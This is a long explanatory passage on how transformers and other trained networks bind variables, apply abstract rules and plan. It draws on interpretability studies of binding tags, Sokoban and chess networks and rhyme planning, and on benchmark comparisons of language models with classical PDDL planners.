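Addition is enough for binding here because a transformer keeps a separate vector for each position in the text. Plate needed convolution because he encoded a whole fact in one vector.

To isolate the tags in LLaMA-30B, a model with about 30 billion weights, Feng and Steinhardt averaged the difference between the activity for the second country and the first over 500 samples. The countries varied, so their own vectors averaged out and left the difference between the two tags. Adding this difference to the first country and subtracting it from the second should swap their tags, and the model should then place Alice in Bangkok. They did the same for names:

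| Tags swapped | Still gives Alice's original city | Still gives Bob's original city |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 100% |
| Countries | 0% | 3% |
| Names | 0% | 1% |
| Both | 97% | 99% |

The last row is especially good evidence, since a change that merely damaged the network wouldn't be undone by a second one. Random changes of the same size had almost no effect.

The tags are also fairly general. Feng and Steinhardt replaced the tags in a version of the task with three people. Accuracy was 88% with tags from the same task, 80% with tags from a task about fruit and 71% with tags from one about coloured shapes. Random vectors gave 31%, about the same as guessing. A tag can therefore be used for whatever entities a text mentions, like a phase in SHRUTI. The interventions worked better in larger models, but in one question-answering task the model used a different method of binding.

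### Longer lists

Later work suggested that these tags record order, so that a model looks for the second country because Bob was the second person. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, tested this on lists of up to 20 groups, using nine models with 2 to 72 billion weights. A short example shows their method. In the first text, Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie and Tim loves tea, and the question is what Tim loves. In the second, Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam and Tim loves tea, and the question is what Ann loves. They copied the activity at the last token from the second run into the first, just before the model would retrieve its answer. The new answer depends on what that activity carries:

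| Information in the copied activity | Answer in the first text |
|---|---|
| Second place in the list | Jam |
| The name Ann | Ale |
| A pointer to "pie" | Pie |

Order, name and pointer all affected the answers. Order dominated at the beginning and end of a long list, but in the middle it accounted for only about 20% of the model's behaviour, and many of the remaining answers came from neighbouring groups. The name and the pointer gave more precise signals there. The pointer is useful because a transformer processes each word using only that word and earlier ones. When it processes "Tim" in "Tim loves tea", it can't yet use "tea", so it can't store the drink with the name for a later question about who loves tea.

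A formula combining the three signals predicted one model's probabilities for the possible answers with a similarity of 0.95 out of 1. Using order alone gave a similarity of 0.44, worse than treating all the answers as equally likely.

People in a story usually have several relations to other things. *Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models* (2026) describes how language models keep track of these relations. A model's activity contains a grid-like pattern with a cell for each pair of an entity and a relation, and the model retrieves what fills the relation from the matching cell.

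Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026), in *In-Context Binding Capacity in Language Models*, measured how many pairs a model can take in before its recall falls halfway from its single-pair score to chance. Among 29 open models with up to 12 billion weights, the limit ranged from 3 pairs to 24, the most the test allowed. The median was 3 for models with older training methods and 16 for newer ones. The Pythia models, from the older group, stayed between 3 and 6 even as their size grew 29-fold, so size alone doesn't guarantee more capacity. Adding 256 tokens of unrelated text before the question cut median recall from 54% to 20% in eight models holding eight pairs. These models are far smaller than the leading ones of 2026, so the results don't show how many pairs current systems can hold.

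Poor recall can mean either that a model has lost a binding or that it can't retrieve it, as Ravulapalli and Chadha point out. *Language Models Share a Readout Bottleneck in Working Memory* (Gong, 2026) separated two possible causes in a memory test where the model compares each letter with the one N places back. In 15 models, sharpening attention on the right letter hardly helped, but suppressing the identity of the other letters improved performance in nearly every condition. The models were finding the right item, but the other items were interfering with it. Plate's vectors have a similar weakness, since every other binding in a sum adds noise to the one a network retrieves.

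### Facts that change

Binding is harder when the facts change during a text. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (Tang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses texts that list the contents of seven boxes, describe objects being added, removed or moved, and end with a question about what one box contains.

CodeLlama-13B seems to gather the facts about a box only after the question specifies the box, rather than updating a record of every object's location after each sentence. With such a record, a probe should be able to read the location of every object at the end, but these probes were right less than 30% of the time about objects in the text, against about 12% by chance. Probes for whether an object was in the box that the question asked about reached nearly 90%, against 50% by chance. The model also processes changes to the objects' locations in parallel, not one after another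 through its layers.

Putting an object in a box works much like ordinary binding, but removal is cruder. The model marks the object as removed without linking the mark to a box, and this makes the object a less likely answer for any box. The method works in the original test because each object appears in only one box. Tang and colleagues predicted where it would fail and measured how often two models wrongly left out the object:

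| Situation | CodeLlama-13B | Llama-3.1-70B |
|---|---|---|
| The text removes a hat from box 0, but the hat is in box 3 | 84% | 49% |
| Boxes 0 and 3 both contain a pill, and the text removes the one in box 0 | 56% | 27% |
| The text removes a peach from box 1, then puts it in box 0 | 62% | 1% |

The first case is a slightly unfair test because nobody can carry out the instruction. The second is the old binding problem, in which the model attaches "removed" to the wrong pill. Erasing the mark in CodeLlama restored the missing object in 73% of the failures with two pills, but in only 24% of those with the peach, where the model also has to get the order of events right. The larger model was almost always right in the peach cases, so these failures aren't an inherent limit of transformers.

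### A rule that applies to any word

Binding alone doesn't make an inference. Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, studied how Llama3-70B finds a rule from two examples and applies it to a third case. With everyday words, a problem might look like this:

lamp, fish, lamp

cup, tree, cup

road, pen, ?

The word that completes "road, pen" is "road", because each example follows the pattern ABA. Under the other rule, ABB, it would be "pen". Yang and colleagues chose the words at random so that associations between particular words wouldn't help, and the model still got 95% right. The task is similar to Hadley's "biffle biffle" test, which Spaun passed using a method its designers had built in.

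A transformer layer contains several attention heads, which each carry out their own attention step. Yang and colleagues found three groups of heads that do most of the work:

1. In early layers, symbol abstraction heads compare the words within an example. At the second "lamp", they look back to the first one and pick up its position in the example. The word now has the role A, whatever it means.
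2. In middle layers, symbolic induction heads look back from the end of the text to the last word of each example. They find that it was A both times, and predict A again.
3. In later layers, retrieval heads find the word with role A in the unfinished example, which is "road".

To distinguish a role from a word, the experiments used pairs of examples such as "lamp, fish, lamp" and "fish, lamp, lamp", where the final "lamp" has role A in the first and role B in the second. Copying the activity at the last word from one text to the other pushed the model towards the answer that the other rule would give, so the activity represented more than the word "lamp". Switching off the most important heads in any of the three groups quickly reduced the probability of the right answer to zero. Switching off other heads in the same layers had a comparable effect only when almost all of them were off.

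The circuit is only approximately symbolic. The heads in the first two groups mainly represent roles, but their output also retains some information about the particular words. Yang and colleagues suggest this could explain why the content of a problem sometimes affects a language model's reasoning, as it does people's, when only the form should matter. The patching and switching-off experiments each used small sets of prompts, and the patching was limited to problems the model had solved, so they explain its successes better than its mistakes.

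### Backward chaining in six layers

*A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer* (2024) examines a network small enough to study in more detail. It has six layers, one attention head in each, and 1.2 million weights. The researchers trained it on 150,000 trees, each written as a list of links in scrambled order, with a goal to reach from the top of the tree. Suppose the list is

B → C, A → D, A → B

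and the goal is C. Starting at A, the network has to go to B and then to C. A search from A could waste time on D, but each node has only one parent, so a search back from the goal can't go wrong.

The network learned to search backwards. It first combines the two ends of each link, so that the activity at C includes its parent B, and the activity at B includes A. Later layers start from the goal and climb from parent to parent until they reach the current position. The backward version of SHRUTI couldn't follow this kind of chain, which also links a person to a distant ancestor.

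Each step up the tree takes a layer, so the six-layer network can climb only five links. For longer paths, it also works backwards from other nodes in parallel and joins the pieces, and when that isn't enough, it uses a heuristic. Both probes and interventions support this account. But the network was trained only on trees of this kind, so this result shows that training can produce backward chaining, not that large language models use it.

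A one-layer transformer can find a path through a tree if it writes out its steps. *Multi-head Transformers Provably Learn Symbolic Multi-step Reasoning via Gradient Descent* (2025) constructs one that writes the path from the goal to the root one node at a time. To give the path from the root to the goal, the transformer first writes the goal-to-root path and then reverses it.

### Learning to be systematic

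These circuits explain how a trained network can apply a rule to new words, but training doesn't always produce them. In 2018 Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni trained recurrent networks, including LSTMs, to translate commands such as "walk twice" into sequences of actions. The best network scored over 99% on commands chosen at random from the same set as the training examples. They then trained networks on many combinations of the other verbs but showed them "jump" only by itself. A person who knows what "walk twice" means can understand "jump twice" without an extra lesson, but the best network scored 1.2% on new commands containing "jump".

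Their 2023 experiment with coloured discs changed the training by giving the words new meanings in each exercise. The network couldn't store these meanings in its weights, so it had to learn to work them out from examples, which is called meta-learning. The trained transformer gave the expected answer in 82% of cases, compared with 81% for people, and it also learned to make mistakes similar to theirs. With suitable training, the method solved the "jump" problem too.

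Lake and Baroni's network still failed when the right answer had to be longer than any in training, which is an important gap if systematicity means applying a rule without limit. Goodale and Mascarenhas found other inconsistencies when they tested it. Another objection is that the training itself rewarded systematic behaviour. Lake and Baroni showed that a standard network can acquire this behaviour, but Fodor and Pylyshyn had asked why minds have it in the first place, and specially designed training doesn't obviously answer that question.

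In *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, Li and Webb (2026) offer a better answer, at least for small networks. They trained networks from scratch on the ABA and ABB patterns and varied the data. To detect a symbolic mechanism, they changed the activity at the end of the example from its average for one rule to its average for the other, and counted how often the network's answer switched to the one the other rule would give.

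With 200 training examples, almost no answers flipped, and the networks failed on new problems. With 100,000 examples, all the answers flipped. A network trained on two rules with a vocabulary of 100 words solved new problems, but only 5% of its answers flipped, which suggests that it relied on statistics about individual words. Training on ten rules raised the share of flipped answers to 95%. Networks with small vocabularies also developed the symbolic mechanism if training continued long after they had become accurate.

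In another test, some words always had role A in training and others always had role B. After training, the roles were reversed. Networks with small vocabularies failed, while those with large vocabularies still applied the rule. "Jump" was an extreme case of the same problem, because the networks had never seen it in any combination.

Yang and colleagues had suspected that parts of the transformer's design, such as the way attention compares vectors, might help the mechanism develop. Li and Webb removed these features one at a time, and the mechanism still appeared. It even appeared in a plain feedforward network without attention, though this took about twice as much training. So for these tasks, systematicity came from varied data and didn't depend on a special architecture. But the networks reproduced only the first stage of the circuit in Llama3-70B and applied the rule differently.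 Li and Webb leave open how far the result extends to large models with much more varied training.

*The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (2026) reports versions of Smolensky's tensor products in a wide range of trained models. It argues that explanations of these networks should keep symbols, because symbols help describe how the networks work, but that the networks implement a symbolic system only approximately. Griffiths and colleagues expected this kind of intermediate conclusion. It also fits the binding experiments, in which the models use something like variables but neighbouring items can interfere with them.

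### Mathematical proofs as evidence

The circuits in these studies perform simple tasks, but AI systems can now reason well enough to settle famous open problems in mathematics. GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026) describes six papers, dated 4 December 2026, that OpenAI released on the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture. According to the conjecture, any space with the topology of the four-dimensional sphere also has its smooth structure, which determines which curves and functions on the space are smooth. An internal OpenAI model disproved this by constructing a space with the sphere's topology but a different smooth structure. Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check, accepted the proof.

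Morrison (2026) explains in *The smooth 4d Poincaré conjecture is apparently false!* that the papers contain two arguments. The one with a Lean proof uses monopoles, a tool from mathematical physics. The other follows a research programme that Morrison had helped develop with Kevin Walker and Paul Wedrich. The model therefore built on existing human mathematics, at least for the second argument, but no human had reached the result.

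A proof like this has to use each variable consistently and apply general theorems to particular objects over a long series of steps. It is hard to reconcile with the view that systems based on neural networks can't reason with rules and variables. How much of that reasoning takes place inside the network is a separate question, because three things can contribute:

- The weights supply mathematical knowledge, the ability to bind variables and the choice of each next step.
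- Written steps store intermediate results, which allows longer chains of reasoning.
- External tools can calculate exactly, search for information or reject a faulty proof.

In the experiments on names and word patterns, the models answer immediately, without written steps or tools, so the binding must take place in the network's own activity. Tang and colleagues' work suggests one way written steps help. In CodeLlama, one of the signals that an object has left a box weakens as further changes accumulate, and writing down the current contents breaks a long series of changes into shorter ones.

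Lean's acceptance of a proof is excellent evidence that the theorem is true, but it doesn't show how much the model, its written steps and its tools each contributed to finding the proof. Lean checks only whether each line follows from the others, so the result would be the same if a person had written the proof. To measure each contribution, researchers would have to give the same problems to the same model with and without written steps, and with and without tools.

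### The dispute over tools

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of relying on neural networks alone, sees tool use as a victory for neuro-symbolic AI, which combines networks with symbolic programs. In *How o3 and Grok 4 Accidentally Vindicated Neurosymbolic AI*, he argues that much of the field resisted this idea for decades and then proved it right by accident. OpenAI's o3 and xAI's Grok 4 perform better when they can write and run Python code. Python programs are symbolic, so in his view the improvement comes from adding what supporters of pure neural networks had dismissed.

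An anonymous commenter in an online discussion of the essay *o3 and Grok 4 accidentally vindicate neurosymbolic AI* called this a surrender. The commenter wrote that if letting a language model use Python counts as a win for Marcus, the major AI companies have been winning since 2022. In the commenter's view, Marcus used to claim that language models were the wrong approach and has replaced that with a much weaker claim that few people would deny.

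In 2018 Marcus wrote that deep learning should be kept as one tool among many, which is consistent with his later argument. But in *AlphaProof, AlphaGeometry, ChatGPT, and why the future of AI is neurosymbolic* (2024), he also predicted that generative AI "will soon flame out", and it hasn't. In *The Future Is Neuro-Symbolic*, Belle and Marcus make the more moderate argument that larger models alone won't be enough, citing persistent problems with reliable symbolic reasoning.

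Other critics object to neuro-symbolic AI in general. Scientific American quotes Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, who thinks that adding "a symbolic, more manually crafted element is probably a mistake", and reports that Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, has called such approaches "incompatible" with the way neural networks learn. These objections are stronger against rules that people write for a particular task than against a Python interpreter. An interpreter is a general tool, and a model can learn when to use it through training based on whether its final answers are right, without passing errors back through the program.

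Marcus is right about the combined system, since a language model with an interpreter is a hybrid by Kotseruba and Tsotsos's criterion, and the interpreter does some of the reasoning. But better results with Python don't show that a network can't handle variables without it, and experiments by Feng and Steinhardt and by Yang and colleagues found learned mechanisms that do so without any tool. The interpreter also depends on these learned mechanisms. It will keep Mary bound to the variable "recipient" for as long as the program runs, but the network first has to read the story and write a program that assigns Mary, rather than John, to that variable.

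## Planning learned by trained networks

Of the systems described so far, only the spiking-neuron model of the Tower of Hanoi task clearly planned, and it followed a strategy its designers supplied. Networks can also learn to plan from training that includes no planning procedure.

### Planning or reacting

A network may solve a puzzle by learning which move tends to work in each kind of position, without representing anything that comes later. To show that a network plans, researchers have to find a future step represented in its activity before it takes that step, and then show that changing this activity changes what the network does.

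A successful probe doesn't by itself show that a network is planning, because the future may be obvious from the current state, as when an agent stands in a corridor with one exit.

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, add a third requirement, that the network evaluates its plans by predicting their consequences. This requirement is the hardest to test, because a network can drop a bad plan without any visible sign of having evaluated it.

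### Reading and editing a plan in Sokoban

Bush and colleagues studied a network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle game in which an agent pushes four boxes onto four targets on an eight-by-eight grid. The agent can't pull boxes, so pushing one into a corner can make the puzzle unsolvable. The network learns only from rewards and has no component that simulates the game or searches through possible moves. Arthur Guez and colleagues introduced its design in 2019.

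However, the design suits the game. Each of its three layers keeps 32 numbers for every square of the board, and the layers run three times before each move. Researchers call each run a tick.

Bush and colleagues trained two kinds of probe on these numbers. For each square, one predicts which way the next box to leave it will move, or that no box will leave it again. The other predicts the direction from which the agent will next arrive. Each probe uses only the numbers for a single square, yet both kinds did far better than probes given the board itself. Drawn as arrows, their predictions usually form connected routes from boxes to targets. In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) trained similar probes on another network of the same design and could predict over 90% of box movements 50 steps in advance.

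To find out whether the network uses these routes, Bush and colleagues built levels with a short route and a longer one. The network normally takes the short one. They added the probe's vector for "never" to the squares on the short route, and the vector for the required direction at the start of the long one. The network then often solved the level the long way:

| Layer edited | Agent takes the longer route | Agent pushes the box along the longer route |
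|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 56% |
| 2 | 90% | 73% |
| 3 | 99% | 81% |

Random vectors of a similar size succeeded in 28% to 34% of cases for the agent's route and 4% to 32% for the box's.

These levels were simple and built by hand. On difficult standard levels, Taufeeque and colleagues could redirect a box in a chosen direction only 49% of the time, though they succeeded in at least one of the three alternative directions 83% of the time. The network seemed to resist changes that would have jammed a box against a wall, which suggests that it takes some account of consequences. Editing the agent's own predicted path worked only 7% of the time, so the plan seems to consist mainly of routes for the boxes.

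### How a route grows

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, found that they could read the network's plan without probes. The network's three layers have 96 channels in total, each holding one number per square, and the researchers identified 59 of them as path channels. For example, a high value in one path channel might mean that a box on that square will go right. Erasing what the path channels had stored from the previous step lowered the share of levels solved by 58%, compared with 11% for the other 37 channels.

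Suppose that a box has to go two squares down and two squares right to reach its target. The network builds the route as follows:

1. Weights that read the board switch on a few path channels next to the box and next to the target.
2. At each tick, other weights extend these pieces by a square or so, forwards from the box and backwards from the target. Some weights continue in a straight line, and weaker ones add turns.
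3. Walls and other obstacles produce negative activity. This spreads back along any route that runs into them and erases it, which allows another route to take its place.
4. Where two directions compete on the same square, each suppresses the other until the stronger one wins.

The weights in the second step encode the rule that a box pushed right ends up one square to the right. The network learned this rule in training, but it didn't have to learn it separately for every square, because its design applies the same weights across the whole board, much as Barceló and colleagues' graph networks apply the same rule at every node. The network had trained only on small boards, but when the researchers multiplied the route-extending weights by 1.4, it solved a level of 40 by 40 squares.

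It is less clear whether the network searches, meaning that it compares several plans and selects the best. In 2024 Taufeeque and colleagues found no sign that it assigned a value to each plan, and tentatively concluded that it doesn't search. The later work found a simpler kind of comparison. In a level with two equally good routes, both were active at first, and then the slightly stronger one suppressed the other. When the researchers cut the connections between the two directions, both routes stayed active. But the network generally selects the route that connects to the target first, which may not be the one with the highest reward. Shorter routes usually connect first, so this rarely hurts the network's performance much.

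### Buying time to think

If the network improves its plan a little at each tick, extra ticks should help. Bush and colleagues held the agent still for the first five steps of each level, which gave the network 15 more ticks, and the plan they decoded with probes became steadily more accurate. Taufeeque and colleagues found that six such steps raised the success rate by 4.7%. In the levels that the network solved only with the extra steps, it had otherwise put its first box on a target about four steps too early. The benefit declined slightly beyond 16 steps.

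The network also learned to give itself this time. It sometimes walks in a circle without touching a box, although every step reduces its reward. Most circles start within the first five steps of a level, when the plan is still poor. The probe for box directions scored 51% at the start of a circle and 68% at comparable moments elsewhere, and the plan improved faster during the circles. Forcing the network to pause six times at the start of a level eliminated about three quarters of the early circles, which is strong evidence that most of them give the network time to plan.

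Bush and colleagues also report evidence of planning in the game Mini PacMan and in a Sokoban network of a different design. They leave open whether a general-purpose network would learn to plan in any environment.

### Looking ahead in chess

Leela Chess Zero is a chess engine that combines a neural network with a search program. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) studies the network without the search program. The network is a transformer with 15 layers and a vector for each of the 64 squares, and it selects a move in a single pass.

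In one chess puzzle used by Jenner and colleagues, White sacrifices a knight on g6, a pawn captures it, and a white rook moves to h4 and gives checkmate. If the network looks ahead, its activity at h4 should affect its decision to move the knight, before the rook has moved. The researchers tested this by replacing the network's activity at one square at a time with its activity from a slightly altered board. Across 22,500 puzzles, patching the square of the player's second move in this way in the tenth layer had an average effect equivalent to lowering the probability of the right first move from 50% to 13%. Excluding the altered square and the square of the first move, the most influential other square had an average effect equivalent to a fall from 50% to 37%.

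A probe could also identify the player's second move with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for the same kind of probe on an untrained network. However, the results concern only one line of play, and all the puzzles were ones that Leela had solved and a weaker network had not, so they don't show how often Leela looks ahead in ordinary positions. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) found weak traces of the player's fourth move, six half-moves after the first, and evidence that the network considers alternative lines. Disturbing the squares of one line often made the network choose the other. The effects varied greatly with the type of position.

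A network can also find the right move internally and then play a different one. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, collected 8,648 puzzles in which a middle layer of Leela's network favoured the winning move but the final output did not. Look-ahead worked normally in these positions, but the later layers favoured safe moves, and most of the winning moves involved a sacrifice. Steering the network away from this preference recovered 71.7% of the lost solutions.

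Unlike the Sokoban network, which developed its method with no planner to imitate, Leela's network was trained on examples produced by an explicit planner. It learned to predict the moves that a search program had favoured.

### Selecting a rhyme before writing the line

Researchers at Anthropic found in 2025 that Claude 3.5 Haiku sometimes plans a rhyme before writing a line of verse, even though it writes one token at a time. They gave it a line ending in "grab it", and it continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Activity representing "rabbit" and "habit" was already present at the line break before the second line. When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", the model wrote "His hunger was a powerful habit", so the planned word also affected the words leading up to it. In a sample of 25 poems, inserting the activity for another word made the model end its line with that word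 70% of the time. The researchers found planned words in only about half of the poems they examined, though their method may have missed some.

In *What's the plan?* (2026), Maar, Paperno and colleagues tested 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion weights. They calculated the average difference in a model's activity between lines with two different rhymes, then added it at one position near the end of the first line. This usually made the model end the second line with the new rhyme about as often as it rhymed without the intervention.

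This result alone doesn't show planning, because the edit may only change the model's record of the sound it has to match, which it could look up when it reaches the last word. A better test removes the first line and the last word of the second, then has the model complete what is left. The models still produced the intended rhyme more often than chance, and after an edit they tended to produce the new one. They had therefore already fitted the middle of the line to its ending. The models also switched between "a" and "an" to fit an answer they hadn't yet written.

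Researchers disagree about how widespread such planning is. Maar and colleagues consider it universal, and found it even in models with a billion weights. But *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) found that Gemma-2-2B, with about two billion, solved Anthropic's rhyming task by improvising. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) offers the explanation that models learn to plan piecemeal. A small model may learn to plan for "a" or "an", which comes up constantly, without learning to plan couplets. The location of the plan also differs. According to *Where's the Plan?* (2026), information about the rhyme appears at the line break as models grow, but its strength varies considerably between model families.

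### Formal planning problems

Choosing a word in advance is a modest kind of planning. Harder tests use the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL), which specifies a problem's objects, starting state, and goal, and the conditions and effects of every action, so a program can check any proposed plan.

Blocksworld is a standard planning problem in which a hand rearranges stacks of blocks, holding one block at a time and picking up a block only if nothing is on top of it. Karthik Valmeekam, Subbarao Kambhampati and colleagues included it in PlanBench, a set of planning tests for language models. PlanBench's Blocksworld problems have at most five blocks and need at most 16 steps, but early models often failed them. *Search, Fail, Recover* (2026) attributes such failures to the difficulty of tracking the blocks over many dependent steps and of recovering from a move that makes a necessary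 action impossible.

Mystery Blocksworld replaces the names of the actions and relations in Blocksworld with unrelated words. The logic is the same, so the change doesn't affect a conventional planner. Early language models did much worse on it than on the original, which suggested that they relied on what they had read about stacking blocks.

Newer models are far better. Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, created 360 new problems in eight domains, with up to 477 blocks in Blocksworld. They compared language models with LAMA, a widely used classical planner, and with two winners of the 2023 International Planning Competition, DecStar and Scorpion Maidu. In the disguised version, random strings replaced all the names. An updated version of the study includes models from 2026:

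| System | Solved with ordinary names | Solved with disguised names |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| LAMA | 204 | 204 |
| DecStar | 227 | 227 |
| Scorpion Maidu | 234 | 234 |

The language models had no tools, so they can't have used a conventional program to find these plans. But they wrote out their reasoning, and the results don't separate the contribution of the weights from that of the written steps.

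Gemini 3.1 Pro consistently recognised four of the eight disguised domains from their structure, which could have let it use familiar strategies. It never recognised the other four. But it solved a net seven fewer problems in each group of four when the domains were disguised, so recognition can't explain most of its success. Its performance varied by domain. It solved 44 of 45 problems about making sandwiches, compared with 23 for Scorpion Maidu, but only 16 of 45 about planetary rovers, where LAMA solved 34.

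The comparison also favours the language models in computing power. Each classical planner ran on one processor core with 8 gigabytes of memory and a limit of 30 minutes per problem, though it often needed only seconds. DeepSeek-R1 alone needs over 1,000 gigabytes of memory on specialised chips.

Other kinds of planning remain difficult. *MindTopo* (2026) tests models on puzzles about topological properties, such as how things are connected. GPT-6 Astra, a newer model than any in Corrêa and colleagues' study, averaged 49.8% on the planning tasks in the core set. It scored 82% on the easiest level, where people scored almost 100%.

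### The dispute over the Tower of Hanoi

In *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), researchers at Apple gave puzzles of increasing size to reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before answering. Accuracy fell to zero beyond a certain size. One of the puzzles was the Tower of Hanoi, where each additional disk roughly doubles the length of the shortest solution, from 255 moves for eight disks to 32,767 for 15.

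Some critics attributed the failures to random sampling. Models usually choose each token partly at random, so a long list of moves gives many chances for error. But when the Apple researchers turned this randomness off in DeepSeek-R1, the model did worse. It failed completely at eight disks, whereas with randomness it solved 18.2% of attempts at eight and failed completely only at nine. In a block-stacking puzzle, its performance collapsed at four blocks without randomness and at 30 with it. Random errors therefore weren't the main cause, but the block-stacking result also shows that the point of collapse can depend heavily on how the model generates text.

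*Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) objects that the test required models to write out every move. It reports a preliminary test in which several models were asked for a program that solves the puzzle with 15 disks, and succeeded with very high accuracy in fewer than 5,000 tokens. This result shows that the models could state the method. But the Tower of Hanoi is a common programming exercise, so they may have remembered the program, and writing a procedure is a different task from carrying it out without mistakes. A limit on output also does not explain the failure at nine disks, since a list of 511 moves takes only a few thousand tokens.

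The comment's argument about difficulty is more convincing. A simple rule determines every move in the Tower of Hanoi, so a long solution takes many moves but little planning. Other puzzles offer many choices at each step. This difference could explain why a model can make over 100 correct moves in the Tower of Hanoi and still fail a much shorter problem.

Another objection concerned River Crossing, a puzzle in which pairs of people have to cross a river under restrictions on who may be together. The puzzle has no solution with six or more pairs and a boat for three, so a model's failure on these larger tests isn't evidence that it plans poorly. But the objection doesn't explain why DeepSeek-R1 also failed with three pairs, who can cross in 11 moves.

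The collapses were real failures of those models, but they don't establish a permanent limit on plan length. In Corrêa and colleagues' tests, GPT-5 produced a valid 1,729-step plan for a problem about controlling a lift.

### Finding a plan and guaranteeing that it works

Kambhampati and colleagues argued in 2024 that language models can't plan by themselves but can help with planning. In their proposal, a language model generates a plan and external programs check it. If the plan fails, the programs return a description of the errors, and the model generates another plan.

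Checking a plan is much easier than finding one. A verifier goes through the actions in order, confirms that each one's conditions hold, and updates the facts after each action. It then checks whether the goal has been met. If a model outputs a plan in which John gives Mary the book and then buys it, the verifier rejects the plan at the first action because John doesn't own the book yet.

They argued in part that a model spends a constant amount of time on each token, and that such a system "cannot possibly be doing principled reasoning on its own". But writing out steps gives a model extra passes through its network, and so more computation. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote substantially more on the disguised problems, sometimes reaching its limit of 65,536 tokens. The Sokoban network, which does a fixed amount of computation per move, similarly gains more by walking in circles.

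Corrêa and colleagues' results therefore show that language models can plan by themselves, but their plans still need to be verified. A planning method is sound if every plan it returns is valid, and complete if it finds a plan whenever one exists. Classical planners can have both properties, although completeness is of limited use under a time limit, and LAMA left 156 of the 360 problems unsolved. A language model has neither property. Corrêa and colleagues could trust its plans only because they checked each one with VAL, a program that validates PDDL plans, and discarded those that failed. This check makes the combined system sound but can't make the system complete, because the model may never propose a plan that works.

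Models can also check their own plans. *Enhancing LLM Planning Capabilities through Intrinsic Self-Critique* (2025) applies this method to Blocksworld and to a version of it with deceptive names. Self-critique can increase the number of valid plans, but a model can make mistakes in checking as well as in planning, so a plan it approves may still be invalid.

An external verifier such as VAL can only check a plan against the problem description. If the description omits the shop's closing time, VAL will accept a plan in which John arrives after the shop has closed. A valid plan may also be longer than necessary. In Blocksworld, Gemini 3.1 Pro often moved every block to the table and rebuilt the stacks from scratch. Finding the shortest plan is harder, and Corrêa and colleagues say that classical planners still have a decisive advantage at it.
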